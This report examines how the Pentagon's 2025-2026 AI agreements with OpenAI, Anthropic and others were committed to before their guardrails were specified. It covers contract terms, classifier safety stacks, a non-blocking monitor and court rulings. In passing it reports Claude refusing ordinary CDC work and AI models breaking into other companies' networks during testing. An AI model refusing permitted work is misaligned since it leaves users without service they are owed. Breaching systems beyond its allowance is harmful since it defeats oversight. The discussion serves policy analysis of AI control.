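# Signing High-Stakes AI Contracts Before the Safeguards Are Specified

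## What does it mean to commit before safeguards are specified?

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI on 7 March 2026, eight days after the company agreed to run its AI models on the US Department of Defense's classified networks. She objected that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined", as Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) reported. A guardrail is any limit on what an AI system will do or what people may use it for, whether set by a contract, software or a working procedure.

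Buyers and sellers of AI for high-stakes work, such as military targeting or intelligence analysis, sometimes commit to a deal before settling what its safeguards must do. What are the drawbacks of doing this, and could the parties have written down something testable before they signed?

Kalinowski ran hardware and operations within OpenAI's robotics division. Some early reports said she headed all of robotics, but The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) carries the company's correction. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. The Next Web's *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) quotes her calling the issue "a governance concern first and foremost", and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself described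 the deal as "definitely rushed". OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, the company added that it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready. Both accounts can be true, depending on which day counts as the commitment and how exact a limit must be before it counts as defined.

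### The commitment date and the specification date

The commitment date is the day backing out of a deal becomes costly. The specification date is the day the parties agree in writing on a guardrail specification, which sets out what a guardrail must achieve, how to measure that, who measures it, and what happens if the guardrail fails. If the commitment date comes first, any safeguard added later is a retrofit, and whoever wants it has less bargaining power because their threat to walk away is weaker.

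Withdrawing from a deal gradually becomes harder, so more than one date could count as the moment of commitment. An announcement puts the reputation of whoever makes it at risk, and a signature creates legal duties, though these are sometimes small. The prototype contract with OpenAI that the Pentagon announced in June 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department had legally obligated just under $2 million at the award, about 1 percent, according to Breaking Defense (2025). A buyer can also sign small contracts to delay a larger commitment. Officials at Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find potential targets in imagery, gave several vendors modest test contracts before committing to bigger purchases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

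Dependence in daily operations is probably the strongest form of commitment, and the one whose start is hardest to pinpoint. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman cites a Washington Post report about Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. According to the report, commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would invoke government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. By then, any right Anthropic had on paper to withdraw was of little practical use.

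The same contract wording can therefore be late by one measure and early by another. OpenAI published new language against domestic surveillance on 2 March 2026, three days after striking its classified agreement and more than eight months after its prototype contract with the Pentagon. But the language was early relative to its own signing, because the parties had not formally signed the revision by the next morning, according to Axios sources cited in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

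Outsiders may not be able to determine the dates. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes contract papers that the outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. On 6 February, OpenAI and the government both signed a document that refers to an expanded contract, and OpenAI signed a later version on 27 February. The released text of the earlier version included a request for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this text was a draft and that it rejected the phrase. The Pentagon's lawyer confirmed that the text was the executed contract, then withdrew the confirmation.

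### Four kinds of guardrail

Guardrails differ in when they act and on whom. OpenAI's statement contains examples of four kinds.

Usage restrictions are contract terms that forbid certain uses without preventing them. OpenAI's agreement includes restrictions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and domestic law enforcement, and each works only if the people using the system follow it.

Technical safeguards act on the request itself. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack around the deployed model, including classifiers, which are smaller models that flag or block forbidden requests or answers. It also supplies its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices in the field, where a weapon could carry them.

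Procedural safeguards put a person at a set point in the work. For example, OpenAI promises security-cleared engineers alongside the government's users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". Such procedures may achieve very little unless they also specify what those people are allowed to see or stop.

Remedies apply after a breach. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. Tillipman objects that by then the forbidden use has already happened, and that termination means withdrawing the technology altogether, which is a blunt response to one bad use. She thinks the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection, because software can block a request when someone makes it.

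The distinction matters for the two dates because each kind of guardrail can have its own specification date. A ban may be complete at signing even though nobody has decided how reliably the classifier that enforces it must work. Different kinds of guardrail can also conflict. OpenAI's contract allows use "for all lawful purposes", and the company says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack. Tillipman asks in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* which provision would control if the stack blocked a lawful request. The parties have not published the contract language that would settle this.

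### From a principle to an acceptance test

The word "defined" covers a wide range of precision. The table takes one limit, on domestic surveillance, through four levels.

| Level | The limit at that level | What the parties could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | No mass domestic surveillance | What counts as surveillance, and how much of it is "mass" |
| Defined prohibition | No deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of US persons or nationals, including with personal data bought on the market | Whether the safeguards stop such use, and how often they fail |
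| Measurable requirement | Of 1,000 test requests to track US persons, the system answers at most 10; of 1,000 permitted requests, it blocks at most 20 | Who writes and runs the test, on which version, and what a failure costs |
| Acceptance test with a consequence | An evaluator named in the contract runs that test on the version due for delivery; the buyer neither uses the system nor pays for it until it passes | Whether the test requests resemble real ones |

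The principle and the prohibition paraphrase OpenAI's published terms, but the figures lower down are invented for illustration. Under them, a safeguard may let through at most 1 percent of forbidden requests (the miss rate) and wrongly block at most 2 percent of permitted ones (the false-block rate). A requirement needs both limits because a system that refused every request would have a miss rate of zero but be useless.

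On this scale the dispute between Kalinowski and her employer looks narrower. When OpenAI announced the agreement, it had published principles and some contract language, including a bar on "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The more exact prohibition came three days later, which supports her complaint about the announcement. By then OpenAI could fairly say that its red lines were clear, but it had published no number that a tester could check. A measurable requirement may exist in the parts of the contract that the public cannot read. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the amendment of 27 February has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

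Turning a prohibition into a measurable requirement is hard. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not exist yet because the systems vary too much. But a contract without measurable requirements is hard to enforce. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements, in order to get new capabilities quickly, and officials then found that they could not hold vendors to account for their weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. These requirements cover how well the system works rather than its guardrails, but undefined guardrails are hard to enforce for the same reason.

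A broad ban remains useful even when the contract also specifies a precise test. A system can pass a test whose requests are too easy, or too unlike what analysts really type, and still do what the parties meant to forbid. The ban covers the cases that the test missed.

### How the US government buys AI

How much of this a buyer can settle before signing depends partly on the purchasing route. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR, is the main rulebook for federal contracts, and its Part 12 governs commercial purchases, including ordinary software. Under the revised text in the *FAR Overhaul*, agencies must accept the licences that vendors customarily give the public for commercial software, provided these are lawful and meet the agency's needs. Agencies generally may not demand technical information that the public does not get. For commercial services, they are to rely on the contractor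 for all inspection and testing before delivery. The vendor's own usage policy is thus the starting point. Tillipman explains that an agency can ask for more, but the vendor has to agree and often wants something in return. An agency would have to negotiate in this way for an independent measurement of the miss rate.

Existing contracts leave even less room to negotiate. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated deals, including one for ChatGPT, and an agency that orders from the catalogue gets the terms GSA negotiated. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told GAO that they used an existing contract to meet a deadline for an AI tool that helps communities plan for natural hazards. As a result, they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA itself bought maintenance software that came with a chatbot it had not required.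 In such cases, the commitment date can pass before anyone at the agency has thought about guardrails. Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies much more freedom to negotiate their own terms, but it is slow. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the FAR can take two years to award.

The FAR does not cover other transaction agreements. The Pentagon used this route in 2025 for prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, and documents obtained by The Intercept treat OpenAI's classified deal as a later version of its prototype contract. The parties to such an agreement can negotiate almost everything, including usage limits, tests and the procedure for disputes, so a guardrail that neither side raises will not be in the contract. The Pentagon also narrowed the bargaining in advance. In January 2026, Tillipman reports,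 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, regardless of the vendor's own policy.

U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* is the statute behind these agreements. If the Pentagon chose the participants competitively, it may give them a production contract without a new competition once they have "successfully completed" the prototype. The statute does not define success, so the parties could make a guardrail test one of the criteria for completion. If they leave it out, the system could go into production without anyone having measured its safeguards. For a prototype that the department expects to cost between $100 million and $500 million, a senior contracting official must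 put certain findings in writing, but none of them concerns safeguards.

AI also reaches government users inside another contractor's platform. Claude is on classified networks through the Maven Smart System of Palantir, a data-analysis company, separately from Anthropic's own prototype agreement. The government has a contract with Palantir, which has a commercial agreement with Anthropic. The government can negotiate the platform's terms directly, but Anthropic's limits bind it only as far as Palantir's contract passes them on. Tillipman points out that Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon may therefore not determine how soldiers use the model in the field. If the platform changes models, a miss rate measured on Claude would also not apply to the replacement. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said in March 2026 that its products would probably work with other language models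 in future, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

### Why failures are easier to find

Cases that ended badly are better recorded than those that didn't. Kalinowski resigned publicly, and the press covered it. If OpenAI and the Pentagon had signed early, added adequate safeguards a month later and run into no trouble, there would have been no resignation and little for the press to report. Some disappointing projects also leave little record. Veterans Affairs retired a tool for detecting suicide risk in January 2023, and its officials told GAO that they had not documented any lessons from it. GAO describes its own sample of 13 AI purchases as nongeneralizable.

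A well-documented case can show how an early commitment did damage and what a retrofit cost, but not how often early commitments do damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agencies make 1,000 AI purchases and commit before specifying safeguards in 900 of them. Twenty purchases end in harm, including 18 where the agency committed first. The rate of harm is 2 percent whether agencies commit first (18 in 900) or not (2 in 100), but a list of only the failures would make early commitment look damning because it preceded 90 percent of them. Calculating the real rates would require records of the uneventful purchases as well, and GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it examined systematically collects lessons from buying AI.

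## What happened in the Pentagon's AI agreements of 2025 and 2026?

The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies are far better documented than most AI purchases because Anthropic sued the government and The Intercept sued for the contracts. The record still has gaps because the government redacted much of what it released. The table lists each commitment beside the safeguards the parties had specified by then, as far as the published record shows.

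| Date | What the parties had committed to | What they had specified about safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million | Briefings and exercises on risk in all four; two forbidden uses in Anthropic's usage policy |
| 9 January 2026 | A Pentagon policy that every AI contract must allow "any lawful use" | Nothing new; the policy removes vendors' own limits |
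| 6 February | An expanded agreement with OpenAI | Disputed: the released text asks for "minimal refusal rates", and both parties call it a draft |
| 27 February | OpenAI's deployment on classified networks | Principles in public, and a "System Oversight" section that the government redacted |
| 28 February | The same | Published bans, mostly tied to existing law, without figures |
| 2 March | The same, plus an amendment that was still unsigned the next morning | A more exact ban on domestic surveillance, without figures |
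| Later in 2026 | Agreements with Google, xAI and other companies | No oversight section in the Google and xAI documents released so far |
| August 2026 | The agreements above | Safety measures that the White House and the companies were still working out in secret |

### The prototype agreements

The military used Anthropic's models before those of its rivals. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The four prototype agreements followed that summer. Accounts of OpenAI's agreement differ on its timing and length. Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports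 that the Pentagon announced a one-year contract in June, whereas The Intercept describes a two-year deal signed in July.

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In the documents, all four companies make similar promises to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed, carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", and play through scenarios with officials. In return, the Pentagon could share test datasets and briefings on its missions. These activities produce advice, and nothing in the text that The Intercept describes requires a model to refuse a request or pass a safety test, though the redacted passages may contain more.

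Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. But the Pentagon also had its own evidence. Before it approved a new Claude model for operations, the department and its cloud providers tested the model with prompts that imitated real work and compared its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised the tests. The department therefore already had much of what it needed for an acceptance test, although the court's description of the testing includes no pass mark for refusing forbidden requests.

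Anthropic's written usage policy for Pentagon work always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy was looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the court's order, called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he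 did not know.

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners adapted the service to the agency's work. A limit on the false-block rate would cover such failures, which help explain why a government buyer might ask for fewer refusals.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December until early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses.

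Anthropic's case was partly technical. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that the people who wrote existing laws did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 15 January he sent detailed proposals for guardrails. He said they were based on an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor if it preferred.

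Pentagon leaders objected to giving a vendor the final say. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable a model or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also said that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a limit that allows exceptions needs a rule for who grants them and how fast, and the dispute over the December meeting suggests that the two sides had not agreed on one.

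On 9 January Hegseth settled the question for every vendor with an AI strategy memo that set a 180-day deadline, 8 July, for the "any lawful use" clause. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Lee, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes the memo as one of two key memoranda released that day, setting out "pace-setting projects" and powers to remove barriers. One of the memo's headings reads "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

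Tillipman points to a second instruction in the memo, for the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. Hegseth openly argued for committing first because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. The General Services Administration has since proposed a similar clause for civilian agencies, which would bar AI systems from refusing a request because of the vendor's policies.

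### The disputed contract of 6 February

On 6 February, OpenAI and the government signed a document accepting an expanded prototype agreement, numbered P00003. The text of P00003 that the government later released requires OpenAI to deliver, among other things, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept, which published the phrase in September 2026.

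If the parties signed that text, they agreed to a written requirement about refusals three weeks before OpenAI announced its red lines, and the requirement worked against such limits. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably means few safeguards or none. A milder reading is that the Pentagon only wanted to avoid the kind of trouble the CDC had. The wording fits both readings because it gives no number and does not distinguish requests the model should refuse from those it should answer.

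OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in their contract. The Intercept had requested only final, executed documents, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. The Pentagon's lawyer first confirmed that the text was the executed version, but withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary, suggested that the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full explanation and then stopped answering. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

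The two denials differ in scope. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase appears in no "active" contract. His statement would be true even if the version of 6 February had contained the phrase and the version of 27 February had replaced that earlier version. The later version has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

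Officials sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's account is specific enough to check against the signed P00003. Until the government releases that document, the phrase is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, since OpenAI itself says the Pentagon proposed it, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI accepted.

### The last week of February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

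Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those already relying on it, such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Because the Pentagon could not stop using Claude immediately, he also said Anthropic would continue to serve it for up to six months. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite the ban, including to identify targets, according to The Intercept.

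OpenAI announced its own agreement that evening. Earlier in the week, Altman had voiced support for Anthropic's position, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*. The next night, answering questions on X, Altman admitted that the deal was rushed and added that "the optics don't look good". He said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry, and that if this worked "we will look like geniuses". He justified the haste by the politics of that week, not by the state of the safeguards.

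On 28 February OpenAI published part of the contract and said that government rules kept it from publishing the rest because the system is classified. The published terms allow all lawful uses and tie most of the limits to existing laws and Pentagon policies. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, called the apparent restrictions "window dressing".

The backlash led to the surveillance amendment of 2 March. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Altman approached Michael's office about the contract, and that the agreement appeared to be "on thin ice" unless the parties addressed the surveillance concerns. Besides the new ban, OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its services. It also said the Pentagon would set up a working group with AI companies and cloud providers to discuss new capabilities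 and privacy. The parties can use the group to discuss safeguards after signing, but OpenAI named no standard that the group must produce.

Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic two days after the amendment. On 2 March he had written the memo that called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March, and the next day Michael wrote to Amodei about their latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

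### Had OpenAI waited until its safeguards were ready?

OpenAI says it did not rush, and that it stayed out of classified work until it could do it safely. The dates are consistent with the delay but don't show the reason for it. OpenAI had a Pentagon contract from the summer of 2025 but reached no agreement on classified deployment until the end of February 2026, while Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks.

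OpenAI also obtained protections that Anthropic lacked. Kahn reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued in Altman's question session on X that technical limits combined with contract terms protect better than contract terms alone. She said Anthropic had reduced or removed safeguards in its classified deployments, so it had to depend on its usage policy, and "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything." Judge Lin's findings largely support Mulligan's description of Claude Gov, whose monitor could not block anything.

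The second half of OpenAI's account, that its safeguards were ready by the time it signed, has less support. Altman said on the Friday night that OpenAI had built safeguards as part of the deployment, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). But three days later Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) described technical systems that the company "plans to build". Kahn also described the safeguards as future work, writing that the Pentagon had agreed to let OpenAI build technical limits. These would include classifiers that screen prompts, and might include further training to make the models less willing to cross the red lines.

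Both wordings could be fair if OpenAI already had classifiers for its public products and still had to adapt them to classified work. Even so, when OpenAI announced the deal, it apparently had not decided which techniques it would use.

Tillipman writes that the parties negotiated the classified agreement over just a few days, but the document of 6 February indicates that they had been expanding the underlying contract for at least three weeks. Some of the groundwork may already have been in place, although nothing in The Intercept's description shows that the earlier version covered classified networks.

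The criticism that OpenAI acted in the wrong order is therefore partly right. OpenAI publicly committed to the deal before it had agreed on the final surveillance language and, by most accounts, before it had finished the technical safeguards. This does not show that the military used the models without those safeguards. If OpenAI finished them before the first classified request, only the commitment was premature.

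The amendment also shows that OpenAI kept some bargaining power after the announcement, since the Pentagon accepted a stricter ban within three days. But the Pentagon had just cut off Anthropic and would have struggled if it had lost a second supplier in the same week, so other vendors would probably find it harder to reopen a deal. Altman seemed unsure how long the Pentagon's patience would last. He told staff he hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one rival, probably xAI, would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

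### Agreements with other companies

The Pentagon soon reached follow-up agreements with Google and xAI for its classified networks. PrivacySavvy's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Google, Amazon, and OpenAI Raising Privacy Fears* lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Reflection, OpenAI and SpaceX in a later round, but not Anthropic.

Little is known about how these agreements treat safeguards. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February has a redacted section on "System Oversight", and The Intercept found no such section in any document it received about Google or xAI. This may be because the release included a newer contract for OpenAI than for its rivals, rather than because Google and xAI asked for less. OpenAI's was the only contract for classified deployment in the release, and The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the others.

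The same amendment has a readable clause on the engineers OpenAI had promised to place alongside government users. Their job as described is technical support. They are to help government employees install and use the system, and the Pentagon may send them to combatant commands. If the engineers also have a duty to watch for forbidden uses, the parties must have written it somewhere else.

By the summer, the models' own behaviour had become a concern. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 5 August that the administration and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and that the companies were proposing ideas to keep federal contracts coming. Lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". Hegseth's deadline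 for the "any lawful use" clause had passed four weeks before that report. If any of these measures are applied to the Pentagon's existing agreements, they will be additions made after signing, and secrecy will make it hard for outsiders to judge how well they work.

### The litigation over Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had acted under two different laws. In California, it challenged Trump's order and a designation under a 2010 procurement statute. In the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, it challenged a designation under a 2018 supply chain security law.

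In the California case, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's ban on 26 March, as CBS News reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. The government appealed on 2 April, according to TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). MeriTalk reported that Lin made the block permanent on 27 August but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means.

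Lin based her order largely on how little evidence the government had. The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memo, which warned of back doors and of Anthropic altering Claude during operations. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government backed away from that part of its case. The government was left arguing that it could not trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process.

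She also cited the government's continued interest in Anthropic's products. In April Anthropic discussed its new model, Mythos, with senior White House officials, and news reports said the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

The D.C. Circuit reached a different result. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* reports (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority pointed to Anthropic's built-in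 restrictions, which had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and to a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing military operation overseas.

The judges disagreed about whether a safeguard that its maker openly declares can be a supply chain risk. The majority thought it could, because the restrictions and the unresolved dispute might make Claude unreliable in operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

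The two courts' findings of fact are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Anthropic cannot access or change a model after it is deployed, but it can train the model to refuse requests before delivering it. The Pentagon could have tested for such refusals before accepting the model, and the parties could have agreed in advance how many the Pentagon would tolerate.

The ruling makes it riskier for vendors to offer effective guardrails. Anthropic argues that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The ruling is awkward for OpenAI too, because OpenAI runs its own safety stack and can update the classifiers after deployment, which gives it more power to interrupt military work than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, and Tillipman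 suggests one reason is that OpenAI's contract defines its limits in terms of law and policy that the government interprets.

Anthropic's experience also suggests that writing limits down early may not be enough. Its two bans were in place before the prototype agreement and before commanders came to depend on Claude, but the Pentagon reopened them once its policy changed. Writing them down early gave Anthropic a clear position to defend, but did not oblige the Pentagon to keep accepting them in the next contract.

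Both rulings stand for now. Lin's ruling bars the government's wider campaign against Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the military keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

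## Could anyone test the published terms of the OpenAI agreement?

OpenAI has published about 250 words of its contract with the Pentagon, covering autonomous weapons, surveillance and domestic law enforcement. It has described its other safeguards (cloud-only deployment, the safety stack and the cleared engineers) without publishing the clauses that cover them. The unpublished part of the contract, including the oversight section that the government redacted, may contain definitions and tests that the published text lacks.

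The table shows how far each term goes towards a guardrail specification.

| Term | What a checker would observe | Threshold | Who could check | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Whether any copy of the model runs outside the agreed cloud | No copies | OpenAI, which decides what it delivers | OpenAI may terminate if the government is at fault |
| OpenAI's discretion over its safety stack | Whether the stack is running, and what it blocks | None | OpenAI | None published |
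| Cleared engineers and researchers | Who is present, and what they can see or stop | None | OpenAI and the Pentagon | None published |
| Autonomous weapons clause | Whether the system directed a weapon without the human control that the rules require | Whatever law and Pentagon policy require | Pentagon reviewers | OpenAI may terminate |
| Ban on "unconstrained monitoring" (28 February) | Monitoring of Americans' private information | Unclear; any constraint might be enough | The Pentagon, and OpenAI in part | OpenAI may terminate |
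| Ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance (2 March) | Surveillance of Americans, and the user's purpose | Intent, undefined | The Pentagon, and OpenAI in part | OpenAI may terminate |
| Clause on commercially acquired data (2 March) | Buying or using data to track Americans | "Deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring, all undefined | The Pentagon, which knows where its data came from | OpenAI may terminate |

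Termination is the only consequence OpenAI has named. Poulson lists OpenAI's Pentagon award as an "other transaction" agreement, a type that has no standard disputes procedure. A milder remedy, such as suspending one office's access, therefore exists only if the parties wrote it into the contract.

### Cloud-only deployment

The promise to supply models only through the cloud is the easiest to verify. OpenAI controls delivery, so it should know whether a copy of the model runs on a device in the field. An auditor could check the delivery records and the list of servers without reading a classified prompt or judging anyone's intentions.

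OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they "would require edge deployment", meaning a model that runs on the weapon itself. The argument has some force. Such weapons are attractive partly because they could operate where communications fail (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026), and a drone there could not reach a model in a data centre. But the Pentagon's definition depends on whether a weapon can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator", not on where the software runs. As long as the connection holds, a model in the cloud could in principle pick a target and pass it to a weapon.

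Cloud deployment also does not ensure that a person who approves a strike has properly considered it. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of Israel's Lavender system, whose users spent less than a minute reviewing the targets it generated. The restriction does not limit surveillance either, since analysts would normally search large datasets in a data centre anyway.

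### The safety stack and the engineers

OpenAI says its cloud set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. This is an advantage over a usage restriction alone. But a classifier can only check the request, the answer and any material the user supplies. These usually don't show whether an officer reviewed a target before a strike, or whether a spreadsheet of phone locations came from a data broker.

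The company also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which lets it make its classifiers strict or lax but doesn't require either. OpenAI has promised not to deploy models without guardrails, but almost any guardrail would satisfy that promise. Its discretion might also be narrower than it sounds if, as OpenAI denies, the contract requires models that seldom refuse.

Outsiders can test only the public product. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A tester with a security clearance could put the same request to the classified version and record the result, but the published terms don't assign anyone to do this.

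The promise of engineers and safety researchers is even harder to test because OpenAI has not said what powers they have. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) questions how they could oversee a department with more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Counting the engineers would tell a checker little unless the checker also knew what share of the work they see and whether they can stop any of it.

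More broadly, OpenAI replies that its critics expect too much of contract wording. Kahn reports that Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at the company, said Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any vendor would depend to some extent on how the Pentagon interpreted the terms. That is a fair point about usage restrictions. But if the technical safeguards are to make up for the weak wording, their effectiveness matters more, and OpenAI has published no figures on it.

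### The autonomous weapons clause

OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract clause is narrower, barring the system from independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't prohibit this use where no such requirement exists.

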